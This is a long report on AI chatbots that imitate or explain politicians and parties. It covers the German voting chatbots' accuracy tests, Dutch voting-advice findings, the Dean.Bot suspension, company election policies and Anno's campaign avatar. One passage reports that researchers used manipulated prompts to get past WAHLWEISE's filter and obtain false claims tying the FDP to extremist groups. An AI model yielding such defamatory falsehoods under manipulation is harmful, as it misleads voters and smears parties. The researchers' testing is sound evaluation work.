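Even a perfect detector would only show that a model wrote the words, and politicians now use models themselves. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before 2021 and on generated versions of them. They ran it on newer written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish one, and found a steady rise in undisclosed AI use in both from 2022 onwards. Because a member's official statement can be machine-written and a forger can write a fake by hand, a journalist has to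 trace a quotation to its source to find out whether the politician stands behind it.

If publishers honestly label AI-generated answers, readers don't have to detect them. More than 85% of Herbold's participants wanted any use of AI in public debates to be made explicit, but an impersonator has no reason to add a label.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so the 2024 scores are out of date. Newer studies mostly test people on other kinds of text or test software on politicians' text.

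People are still bad at recognising generated text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants could not distinguish generated news from human-written news, and small models that anyone can download did as well as GPT-4o. The paper's counts need some caution, because it reports 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people but also a minimum of five items each, which would make more than 5,000. Suvanto and colleagues review several studies in which people identified generated text with 50% to 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In another study they cite, people correctly identified 67% of human texts but as few as 32% of generated ones. At that lowest rate, they labelled about two thirds of both kinds as human, so they were not telling them apart.

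If people were already close to guessing when they tried to tell older models' imitations from real answers, better prose cannot make them much worse at it. Newer models may know more about politicians and so misstate fewer positions by accident, but a forger can still tell the model what position to state.

Two studies used software, not human judges, to detect imitated tweets by named politicians, with mixed results. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model complete tweets by 100 members of Congress, given the first 20 characters of a real tweet and a similar older tweet by the same member. They describe the results as "largely indistinguishable" from real tweets, but the imitations were as hard for a simple classifier to detect as a second set of real tweets would have been for only 16 of the 100 members. In *Decoding AI Authorship*,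 Alsadhan (2026) asked three models for tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama without giving them any examples, and found the imitations highly detectable. The most useful clue was perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, because the generated tweets were more regular than the real ones. Helm and colleagues found that adding the older tweet made detection harder, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

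A US experiment from 2026 more closely resembles a voter talking to a party chatbot. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke for one of the two parties. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a Republican chatbot that also opposed them. The study was mainly about polarisation, but participants also rated how accurately the chatbot had represented the party's views.

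Most ratings were at or above the midpoint of a five-point scale. The average was above the midpoint when the chatbot behaved as partisans would expect, agreeing with them if it spoke for their own party and disagreeing if it spoke for the other, and below the midpoint when it did the opposite. The chatbot's position was chosen at random, so these ratings do not show whether it represented the party correctly. They suggest that people judge a party chatbot by what they already believe about the party. If so, people will easily accept a false position that fits the stereotype and may think an accurate account of an unexpected policy is wrong.

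Some participants did not recognise the chatbot's position. When their own party's chatbot disagreed with them, only 54% said afterwards that it had mostly disagreed, perhaps because the researchers had told it to be civil.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes a series of AI-generated impersonations of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing invented policies such as a tax on Christmas decorations, limits on cash withdrawals and a ban on carrying hot drinks in public. The impersonations followed a nearly identical template and targeted people who already distrusted the government. The study could not measure how much they changed anyone's attitudes or behaviour.

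## German chatbots that explain party positions

Chatbots built to explain parties fairly can also give voters positions a party does not hold. Before Germany's federal election of 23 February 2025, two chatbots, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, answered voters' questions about party programmes. No party ran either of them, and both describe parties in the third person ("The FDP favours ...") rather than impersonating them. But a voter who asks where a party stands gets much the same thing a party chatbot would give, a short, confident answer that can be wrong for the same reasons.

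Five students doing research in Cambridge built Wahl.Chat and opened it to the public in January 2025. Shortly before the election, more than 150,000 people had used it, according to *wahl.chat*, a profile by the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where some of the five studied. The tool was funded by donations. Co-founder Michel Schimpf said it cost close to €500 a day to run in an interview with Huber (2025), *German AI chatbot seeks to make it easier for voters to decide*. He said the tool was useful because hardly anyone has time to open five manifestos and compare them. He also said that teachers used it in class and that some politicians used it to understand their own party's programme.

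AIUI, a company in Thuringia, launched the chatbot WAHLWEISE for the 2024 state elections. AIUI's chief executive, Martin Schiele, told heise online's *Electorally* that the company and its partners paid for the chatbot themselves, partly as marketing. On the chatbot's website, the company assured users that they would be voting for "the party that truly represents your interests".

### How an answer about heating went wrong

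Both tools use retrieval-augmented generation, mainly searching the party manifestos. Wahl.Chat used OpenAI's GPT-4o and added news and other outside material through Perplexity, an AI search engine. WAHLWEISE used Meta's Llama. Its makers replaced the party names in the manifestos with aliases so that what the model had already learned about a party would not bias the summary.

*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) reports how Wahl.Chat answered when asked whether the FDP, Germany's liberal party, agrees that people should still be allowed to install heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels. The FDP had already said yes to this question for Wahl-O-Mat. Wahl.Chat replied that the party wants innovative and climate-friendly heating, openness to different technologies, and carbon trading. None of these positions settles whether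 a household may install a new gas boiler, but the model inferred from them that the FDP "could be opposed" to heating with fossil fuels alone.

The correct inference is probably the opposite. In German politics, a party that asks for openness to technologies and a carbon price usually wants households to choose their own heating and pay for the emissions, rather than have the state ban gas boilers. The model also responded to a statement about what the law should allow by describing what the FDP would like people to install, but a party can hope for cleaner heating and still oppose a ban.

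When the researchers asked for a plain yes or no, the reply began with "No" and then repeated its reasoning, including the word "could". A voter who read only the first word would have thought the party held the opposite position. Wahl.Chat made the same mistake about the Christian Democrats (CDU).

The answer alone does not show whether the manifesto contained nothing clearer or the search missed it. One of WAHLWEISE's errors is easier to trace. The Social Democrats (SPD), who held the chancellorship, explicitly promised continued military support for Ukraine in their programme. WAHLWEISE replied that the programme stressed humanitarian and financial help and took no clear position on military support. The search had probably found a passage on aid and missed the one on weapons. In the yes-or-no version, missing that passage led WAHLWEISE to answer, wrongly, that the SPD did not agree with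 military support.

### What the test counted

Dormuth and colleagues, a team of nine centred on TU Dortmund University, checked both tools against the 38 statements in the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat. Parties receive these statements in advance and can add a short explanation to each answer. The team asked each tool about five parties, using two wordings for every statement, which gave 380 answers per tool. One wording offered "neutral" as an option and the other asked only whether the party agreed.

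Wahl.Chat's answer differed from the party's own in 25% of cases, or about 95 answers. In 5.53% of all cases, about 21 answers, it gave the opposite position. In the other mismatches, either the party or Wahl.Chat was neutral, for example where the party agreed and Wahl.Chat reported no clear view. Opposite answers were most common for the FDP and the CDU, at 7.9% each, but that is only six answers per party.

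The political lean of the underlying models does not explain the pattern well. When GPT-4o and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were asked for their own opinions on the 38 statements, their answers matched the Greens' positions 79% of the time on average and those of the far-right AfD 28% of the time. If that lean had carried over, Wahl.Chat should have been most accurate on the Greens and least accurate on the AfD. Instead, it did worst on the Greens, with 32% of its answers wrong, and best on the AfD, with 21% wrong. How plainly each party writes may matter more, though five parties are too few to tell.

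WAHLWEISE's answers differed from the parties' own positions in 54% of cases and depended heavily on how the question was worded. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, it reported agreement or neutrality when the question offered a neutral option, and disagreement when the question did not. Removing the neutral option never changed an answer from disagreement to anything else. The CDU, for example, had chosen "neutral" on restricting the right to strike in critical infrastructure. When the question offered a neutral option, WAHLWEISE reported that the CDU agreed, because the party wanted modern working hours and might therefore be open to restrictions. Without that option, it reported that the CDU disagreed, because nothing suggested that the party wanted restrictions.

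The 54% also includes answers that misled nobody. WAHLWEISE filtered out sensitive subjects and refused to respond to the statement on abortion for any party. The team counted refusals, and replies saying the tool lacked the context to answer, as "neutral". If the party had taken a side, these counted as deviations, just as false positions did.

### When a manifesto and a questionnaire differ

Before the test, Schiele said that his team had used Wahl-O-Mat's questions as a guide while building WAHLWEISE but had not always found concrete answers to them in the manifestos. A chatbot that reports only what a manifesto contains can therefore give a different answer from Wahl-O-Mat's without inventing anything.

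The Greens told Wahl-O-Mat that Germany should push for the EU to abolish its increased tariffs on Chinese electric cars. In their explanation, reprinted in TU Dortmund's *Analyse von KI-Wahlhilfen* (2025), they criticised Chinese subsidies, backed the European Commission in its negotiations with China, and accepted tariffs only as a last resort. Wahl.Chat first answered that the Greens would probably oppose abolition. Asked the same question two days later, it replied that the party's programme contained no explicit position.

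Marlies Hafer, a statistician on the team, called both answers wrong in a TU Dortmund press release (2025). They are wrong when measured against the questionnaire, but the first is a guess and the second may be an accurate account of the programme. Until it mentions the last resort, even the Greens' own explanation reads like an argument for keeping the tariffs.

So neither 25% nor 54% is a rate of fabrication. To find that rate, someone would have to check every deviating answer against the party's manifesto and separate contradictions from guesses and from correct reports that the manifesto didn't address the issue. The claim about the SPD and Ukraine would count as an error under any such method. The heating answer also misattributed a position, since the FDP had publicly taken the opposite side.

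The objection also has limited force because voters want to know where a party stands, and few care which document the answer comes from. The makers could have added the parties' questionnaire answers to the texts their tools searched, since those answers were official and had been public since 6 February.

### Replies from the makers

Huber's interview with Schimpf appeared the day after the university's press release and does not mention the test. When Huber asked whether a chatbot could be objective, Schimpf replied that news and social media are not objective either, that users can open the source with one click, and that the model has instructions to avoid judgemental adjectives. Those instructions affect tone more than accuracy, as the false answer about the FDP contains no judgemental adjectives.

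Schiele told heise online that his team had revised its prompt sixty to seventy times, and that nobody can build a completely secure, error-free system. Dormuth and colleagues used manipulated prompts to get past WAHLWEISE's filter and obtain false claims that linked the FDP to right-wing extremist groups. Few voters would type such prompts by accident, but somebody who wanted to smear a party could publish a screenshot of the result that would appear to come from a neutral source.

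Wahl.Chat may have improved before election day. The researchers finished their main test of the tool by 11 February, and in spot checks between 18 and 21 February they could no longer reproduce all the results. Updates to the tool could explain this, but so could randomness in the model's output. The researchers saw no such continuous change in WAHLWEISE. The 25% therefore describes Wahl.Chat during a few days in early February, and its answers may have been better or worse by the eve of the election.

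### Newer models with the right passage in front of them

Both tools ran on models that are now old. In May and June 2026, Peters and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash, which are newer. To keep search errors out of the results, they put a passage on the party's position directly into the prompt. The passage came from the party's own explanation in Wahl-O-Mat or its Dutch counterpart, StemWijzer, and software rewrote it to open with a clear statement of the position. Using these explanations also removed any mismatch between manifesto and questionnaire. They then repeated the questions after removing the passage, making it less clear, or adding one that contradicted it.

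Three other AI models judged whether each answer represented the passage accurately, avoided praising or criticising the party, and matched the passage's level of certainty.

| Passage in the prompt | Average score, German election |
|---|---|
| Clear | 97% |
| Missing | 86% |
| Vague | 85% |
| Contradictory | 80% |

When the passages were vague, only 61% of answers made clear that the text left the position open, and about a quarter added claims that the text did not support. This repeats the heating error in much newer models. When the passages contradicted each other, GPT and Qwen often followed whichever passage came first in the German test, but not in the Dutch one.

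When given no passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to give a position. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing, then often answered from memory. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position 93% of the time, and Qwen's did 79% of the time. These rates are good, but the elections fell close to the end of both models' training data, so the remembered positions had little time to go out of date.

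The experiment is also relevant to WAHLWEISE's aliases. Hiding the party's name made answers to vague passages slightly more accurate for most parties, but it made GPT and Qwen clearly less accurate on the BSW, a new party. A model may need some information about a party to detect that a passage about it is unclear.

An answer that states a party's position correctly can still misrepresent the party. The models tended to soften the parties' language, most of all the AfD's, so a voter could think the AfD is milder than it is. This finding is less certain than the others because the judges agreed least on it and no human checked their verdicts.

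The score for clear passages suggests that adding the parties' questionnaire answers would have prevented many of the errors in the Dortmund test. But it would have helped with only 38 questions, and people use chatbots because they can ask about other things.

### Do voters check the answers?

Schimpf's defence depends on voters opening the sources. For *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), Zhu, Hartland and colleagues gave 331 people in Germany a voting chatbot in the week before the 2024 European election and later interviewed ten of them. The chatbot was GPT-4o with a special prompt. It had no manifestos to search and gave no sources.

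Most interviewees knew that chatbots make mistakes, but few questioned what this one told them, and none could recall a specific false claim. In the survey, 56% rated its accuracy at 6 or 7 out of 7. Interviewees trusted it because it sounded professional and argued coherently. One interviewee, who disliked AI and had never used such a chatbot, accepted its recommendations until the conversation turned to possible errors, then noticed that it had echoed their opinions throughout. The study measured trust but not accuracy, so it cannot show how much of this trust was misplaced.

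Nine of the ten interviewees wanted to see references, which Wahl.Chat provides, but people who want references may not open them. One interviewee said of Wahl-O-Mat that they "only ever looked at these percentages". References also help voters catch invented text more than bad inferences. A voter who opened the source for the heating answer would find the FDP praising climate-friendly heating, and might think this confirmed the answer.

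The chatbots also have benefits. Interviewees found the chatbot's language easier than Wahl-O-Mat's, and participants without a degree had nearly twice the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge as those with a master's. These findings are self-reported, and the sample was young, left-leaning and unusually familiar with voting tools. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* provides better evidence from three experiments aimed at young adults. Its chatbot, which searched official party documents, improved people's knowledge of party positions and had weaker effects on how they intended to vote. People would presumably also absorb false information from a chatbot that answered incorrectly.

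### Chatbots that recommend a party

Many voters ask a general chatbot instead, and some ask it whom to vote for. Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with the voting aids StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Its statement *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), which lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok among the chatbots, identifies the two parties as the far-right PVV (30%) and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA (25%).

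Other parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA, almost never came first, even when the authority gave the chatbot views that matched theirs exactly. Popularity does not explain this, because the CDA was closing in on the PVV in the polls at the time (The Jakarta Post, *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog*, 2025). The chatbots may have reduced each voter to left or right and then named the best-known party on that side. The authority blamed the way chatbots work, including training data that outsiders cannot verify and web pages that may be wrong or out of date, and did not accuse the companies of deliberate bias.

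A bad recommendation is harder for voters to catch than a misstated party position. They can look up the FDP's view on heating, but to check a recommendation they would have to compare every party on every issue, which is the work they wanted the chatbot to do.

Chatbots connected to the web still make errors. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study by the German media regulator Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, cites earlier research that found errors in web-supported answers. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* reports that the organisation's earlier tests often turned up broken links and incorrect sources. The organisation recommended that chatbots decline electoral questions and refer people to official sites.

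Brazil's election rules ban chatbots from giving voting tips. The Dutch authority asked providers to stop people from using their chatbots for voting advice, and it wants systems that do give such advice to meet the EU's requirements for high-risk AI, which cover accuracy and consistency. It accepts that chatbots can make election information more accessible. That benefit would be lost if chatbots refused to discuss parties at all. A narrower rule might let a chatbot quote a party's published position but not recommend a party. This would be hard to enforce, because a voter could ask which parties share their view on rents, heating and tariffs, one issue at a time, and end up with a recommendation anyway.

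## Dean.Bot and the rules of AI companies

Unlike the German chatbots, which described parties from the outside, Dean.Bot answered voters as a US presidential candidate, imitating his voice. It went online in January 2024 using a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI soon cut off its access.

Dean.Bot spoke as Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman from Minnesota who was challenging President Biden for the party's nomination. Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, had started a super PAC called We Deserve Better to support Phillips, with $1 million from the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to help a candidate if it acts independently of the candidate's campaign. We Deserve Better hired the startup Delphi to build the bot, which voters could talk with in real time on a website.

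OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late on Friday 19 January, four days before the New Hampshire primary, and Delphi took the bot down. In a Reuters report carried by Rappler, an OpenAI spokesperson said the developer had knowingly broken rules against "political campaigning, or impersonating an individual without consent". The suspension was OpenAI's first action against what it saw as misuse of its tools in a political campaign.

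Delphi denied knowingly breaking OpenAI's rules. Its co-founder Dara Ladjevardian told The Washington Post, as quoted in GigaLaw's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate*, that the company had "incorrectly" believed the terms allowed a clone of Phillips. The mistake is understandable on impersonation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) required products that simulated a living person to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody", and Dean.Bot had a label. OpenAI revised its policies on 10 January 2024. A few days later it announced that users could not create chatbots posing as candidates, according to Fung's *OpenAI sets rules to combat election misinformation. It's been tried before*. Delphi had less excuse on campaigning, which OpenAI had restricted since March 2023.

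Schwartz's *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* reproduces the bot's label. In it, the makers introduced "an AI voice bot of Congressman Dean Phillips", warned that it might get things wrong and asked visitors to take its answers "with a grain of salt". Visitors who read the label knew that a machine was talking, but not whether Phillips had approved it.

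### Why Phillips's consent was awkward

Phillips's consent might have answered the charge of impersonation, but it could have created a legal problem. If a candidate cooperates with a super PAC on its spending, US campaign finance law can treat that spending as a campaign contribution, which super PACs may not make. As Schwartz points out, We Deserve Better therefore had to either admit that it had no permission or suggest that Phillips might have broken campaign finance rules.

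Permission alone might not have counted as coordination, depending on what the two sides said to each other and how the rules apply to a chatbot on the group's own website. But a cautious lawyer would have told Phillips to say nothing, and saying nothing would not have given the group his consent. His own campaign could have commissioned a bot without the coordination risk, though OpenAI's ban on campaigning would have stopped that bot too.

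### The bots that OpenAI removed and the ones it left

Dean.Bot, which OpenAI removed, was labeled as AI and promoted Dean Phillips, the candidate it imitated. The OECD's *OpenAI Shuts Down Dean Phillips Impersonation Bot for Campaign Misuse*, an entry in an AI incident database whose classifications are AI-generated, records no actual harm.

At the same time, several unofficial imitations of Donald Trump and fewer of Biden remained in the GPT Store, where users publish chatbots built on ChatGPT. Any of them could have misstated a candidate's position as easily as Dean.Bot. Schwartz suggests that OpenAI moved faster against Dean.Bot because of its political connections. Publicity may also have mattered, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* reports that the ban came in response to a Washington Post story linking Ackman and OpenAI's chief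 executive, Sam Altman, to the super PAC. In its statement, OpenAI mentioned only the breach of its policies.

In June 2024 OpenAI shut down the tools behind two AI "candidates", as CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024) reported. Victor Miller had filed to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, under the name VIC, a customised chatbot that he said would make all the political decisions. The other, AI Steve, was the AI persona of a businessman standing for the British Parliament. Neither bot imitated a politician without consent, so a rule against doing so would not have stopped them.

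### The rules in late 2026

The main AI companies now disagree about whether a campaign may run a chatbot. The table compares the current policies of three of them.

| Company | Campaigning | Imitating a politician | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans mass campaign messages and all public-facing campaign chatbots | Bans "impersonation", and use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Bans deception about the origin of AI content, but a label does not make a campaign chatbot acceptable |
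| Anthropic | Allows it unless it is deceptive | Bans content and systems that "falsely appear to come from or on behalf of" a real candidate or campaign | Requires public chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI |
| Google | Has no specific ban | Bans impersonating an individual "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" | Bans passing off generated content as purely human work in order to deceive |

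OpenAI has kept its ban and defined it more precisely. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list "political campaigning" among the forbidden uses. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that the ban covers written, audio or visual messages produced at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the advocacy is only implied. The ban applies to everyone, whether or not they work for a campaign. Campaign staff may not use OpenAI's tools to write individualised messages for voters, even if a human reviews each one, but they may use them for internal memos and for speeches that a person will deliver.

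Under these rules OpenAI could remove Dean.Bot even if Phillips had signed a consent form. The rules would probably also require removing Senator Brandt's chatbot, at least during a campaign. The student's Meadow Party chatbot is a harder case, because it summarises a manifesto without asking for votes. OpenAI's likeness rule protects "someone", a word that fits a party badly, and the policy doesn't define impersonation. OpenAI is clearer about its ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* forbids users to impersonate "individuals or organizations without consent or legal right".

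Anthropic's rules have changed the most. In *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), Anthropic said candidates could not use its Claude models to build chatbots "that can pretend to be them", so a candidate's consent made no difference. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, banned users from promoting any candidate, party or political position. Anthropic dropped this ban in September 2025 but still forbade deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. It has since loosened the targeting rule by dropping its general ban on appeals tailored to individual voters, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026).

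The current version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, took effect on 12 November 2026. Brandt could now apparently run her chatbot on Claude if it told users that it was AI. Dean.Bot might still break the rules, because visitors could have thought it spoke for Phillips, and a notice that it was AI would not correct that. Anthropic also bans false or misleading information about candidates, parties and policies, and states no exception for honest mistakes. If Brandt's chatbot promised free trains, it could break this rule even though she had authorised it. Clearly disclosed parody is exempt from the general rule on impersonation.

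Google's wording on impersonation has hardly changed since 2024. The impersonation clause in its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies only to people who both hide the imitation and intend to deceive, so Dean.Bot, which carried a notice, would probably have been acceptable. The clause covers individuals, not parties, but broader clauses on fraud and misleading claims could apply to a fake party assistant. A politician who finds an imitation made with Google's tools can file a complaint about misuse of their likeness, but Google accepts such complaints only for images and videos, not for cloned voices or chatbot text.

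Meta has published less on this subject. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that Meta's election statement covered labeling AI-generated advertising and disrupting deceptive campaigns, but not safeguards for its Meta AI chatbot or Llama models. Meta's terms for Llama do forbid the "creation or promotion of disinformation". Among smaller companies, Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, the voice company ElevenLabs has specific election rules, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has no clear election policy.

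Sites where users make characters for other users are also hard to police, since the operator may host thousands of imitations it did not commission. OpenAI has applied one set of policies to all its products since October 2025, so a user who publishes an imitation of a politician through OpenAI must follow the same rules as a developer like Delphi. The Trump and Biden bots of 2024 show that a company with such rules may not look for characters that break them.

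### The argument over blanket bans

A company can apply a ban on all campaign chatbots more easily than a rule that requires the candidate's consent. A moderator checking Dean.Bot for consent would have had to ask Phillips, who had good reason not to reply, whereas a moderator applying the ban only had to see that the bot promoted him. The ban also protects people who miss the notice, such as someone who hears a recording of the bot on social media. OpenAI's own reason for the ban is that the public and governments need time to adapt to AI.

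These rules burden people who use the technology openly. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the company's old ban had also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Politicians who want an official chatbot, with a notice and their full consent, have to find a supplier that allows it. Dean.Bot's makers imagined that within five years anyone could talk to an AI version of the president at any time, and that the president would learn from the combined feedback. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) acknowledges part of the case for such tools, saying that AI can help people engage others across languages and levels of education.

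The ban is also hard to enforce when campaigns use AI privately. OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to help Brandt write a speech, but not to turn the same text into a mass email to her supporters. If she asks for three paragraphs on the coastal railway, OpenAI often cannot tell which she is writing. A public chatbot is much easier to find, because anyone can visit it and all its replies pass through one developer's account. The ban therefore works best against campaigns that use AI openly, which are also the ones most likely to have added a notice.

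A narrower rule could allow a chatbot if the politician has confirmed approval to the company and every conversation begins with a notice saying who runs the chatbot. This would have excluded Dean.Bot, because the super PAC behind it could not legally coordinate with Dean Phillips's campaign, but not Brandt's chatbot. The company would have to verify approvals, which is manageable for a few hundred national politicians but much harder for every town council candidate.

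### Do the rules work?

Early tests suggested that OpenAI was enforcing its campaign ban poorly. In 2023 The Washington Post easily got ChatGPT to break it, as Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports. The Mozilla Foundation later produced personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes with an ordinary subscription.

Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, states that 39 congressional candidates declared payments for OpenAI subscriptions in the 2026 election cycle. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for research and internal work, so a subscription alone breaks no rule. But the Post reported that campaigns were also using AI to court voters despite the companies' limits.

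Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all from its own tests. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how its models responded to 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 600 correctly, and Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%, or all but about one. In longer simulated conversations, where the tester worked step by step towards an influence operation, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. These conversations are closer to what a determined forger would try, and the forger could try again after each failure.

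The legitimate requests included writing campaign content, which Anthropic would have banned in 2024. A model that refused to write it would have followed the old policy but lost marks in this test. The scores therefore measure how well the models follow the current rules, not whether those rules are strict enough. The published results also include no separate figures for requests to speak as a named politician.

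In October 2026 Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules, or about five conversations if that share applies to the whole sample. Anthropic's figures on political use come from Claude.ai, its own consumer app, whereas a developer like Delphi would build a bot on Claude through a separate service. The number of violations is also a weak guide to harm, because a chatbot set up in a single conversation can then talk to thousands of voters.

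Outside testers have found larger gaps in images, audio and video. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots and media tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some tests in October. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six chatbots in the text test refused to endorse false election claims, but every tool tested for media produced convincing fakes, such as a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. These tests focused more on invented events and documents than on imitations of candidates, so they are indirect evidence about persona-aligned models.

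The repeat tests show how quickly safeguards can change. By October, ChatGPT was answering such requests with cartoons, which are hard to mistake for photographs. But Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, and Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Grok's reply to the testers stated that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities".

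Companies catch some abuse after the fact. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. It also set up a "war room" to watch for violations during the midterms (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*). The Iranian case shows that investigators can trace a large operation, but editors had already published the stories by then.

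### Models that nobody can switch off

OpenAI could stop Dean.Bot because every reply came from a model on OpenAI's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own computers. According to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, We Deserve Better planned to try again with an open-source alternative after the suspension. If it had done so, OpenAI would have had no account to suspend.

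Open-weight models usually come with a licence, and Meta could in principle sue someone who used Llama for disinformation. But Meta cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines, and before suing it would have to find out which model a bot used. A group with modest technical skills could rebuild the Swiss party model, which is based on Llama 3, without an account at any AI company.

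OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training other models on their models' output, such as fine-tuning an open-weight model on thousands of speeches that ChatGPT or Claude wrote in a politician's style. Anthropic forbids this without its authorisation. OpenAI forbids it if the new model is meant as a substitute for its own, and a party chatbot might or might not count as one. A builder can avoid both rules by training on the politician's real speeches, which are public and probably better material.

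A voice bot also needs a synthetic voice. If a company such as ElevenLabs supplies it, that company can withdraw it even when the language model runs on the builder's own computer. If the builder runs the voice software locally too, neither the model supplier nor the voice supplier can shut the bot down, and a politician who objects must turn to the website's host, the social media platforms where people share the recordings, or the courts.

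## Politicians who publish AI versions of themselves

Takahiro Anno in Japan and Mark Sewards in Britain, unlike Dean Phillips, published AI versions of themselves under their own names. Anno's avatar is the best evidence so far in favor of doing this. Sewards also authorized his chatbot to speak as him, but he benefited much less from it.

### Anno's avatar in the Tokyo election

Anno was a 33-year-old software engineer and science fiction writer when he ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024, without party backing or money for advertising. He came fifth out of 56 candidates. Nishio (2024) reports in *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election* that he won 154,638 votes, or 2.3%, the most ever for a candidate in their thirties.

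During the campaign, an avatar of Anno took questions on a YouTube livestream that ran nonstop for 17 days. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that it responded to 8,600 questions, about one every three minutes. The total may include questions it declined to answer. Voters could also phone and talk to a clone of Anno's voice. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, linked this option to older people in a talk transcribed on SayIt.

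The incumbent, Yuriko Koike, who won the election, also had an AI version of herself. The Japan Times (2024) describes a video in which "AI Yuriko" promoted her policies and achievements. Voters could only watch AI Yuriko, whereas they could ask Anno's avatar questions.

Anno's avatar used a form of retrieval-augmented generation. According to *The Birth Story of AI Anno*, blu3mo's summary of a talk by three of the developers, the system searched the campaign's material, filtered the results, wrote a reply with GPT-4, and checked the reply for invented claims. GPT-4 also did the checking, so it could have missed some of its own mistakes. It would take an outside test like the one in Dortmund to find out how many.

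Most answers came from a 93-page policy document. If the document did not contain enough information, the avatar apologised, explained that it was still learning, and gave no answer. Shimizu (志水, 2024), in *GPT-4o + LangChain によるカテゴリ生成とカテゴリ分類*, a post by an engineer on the campaign, explains what happened to these questions:

1. GPT-4o sorted them by subject in batches of 15. Because it saw only one batch at a time, it produced about 200 main categories.
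2. A second prompt reduced these to seven, and the team corrected some overlaps by hand.
3. GPT-4o labelled every question again with the new categories.
4. Specialists in each field received the sorted questions and wrote standard answers that the avatar could use.

Shimizu published the post on the eve of the vote, so this round of sorting probably came too late to help many voters. But the method avoids guesses like the one Wahl.Chat made about heating. When the policy document left a gap, Anno's team had a person write the missing answer before the avatar could give it.

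### How voters changed the platform

Anno also posted his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers suggest changes to each other's code, and invited the public to do the same with his policies. One user proposed public funding of the vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus, for pregnant women. Anno's platform included the proposal a day later. Schneier and Sanders note that it has since become national policy, though not necessarily because of the campaign.

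Anno's campaign accepted 87 changes to its platform in 2024, some of them only technical. According to *Community by Design* (2025), the platform then had the highest approval of any in the election. Anno still lost, so voters evidently did not choose a governor on that basis. Nobody can separate the avatar's effect on his vote from that of everything else he did.

Few people know how to use GitHub, so for the 2025 national election Anno's team added Idobata, a chatbot that turns a conversation into a formal proposal. The manifesto then received about 9,700 suggestions. Schneier and Sanders give the totals, and the shares below are rough calculations from them.

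| How the suggestion arrived | Suggestions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the chatbot | About 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
| Other ways | About 200 | 158 | Roughly 80% |

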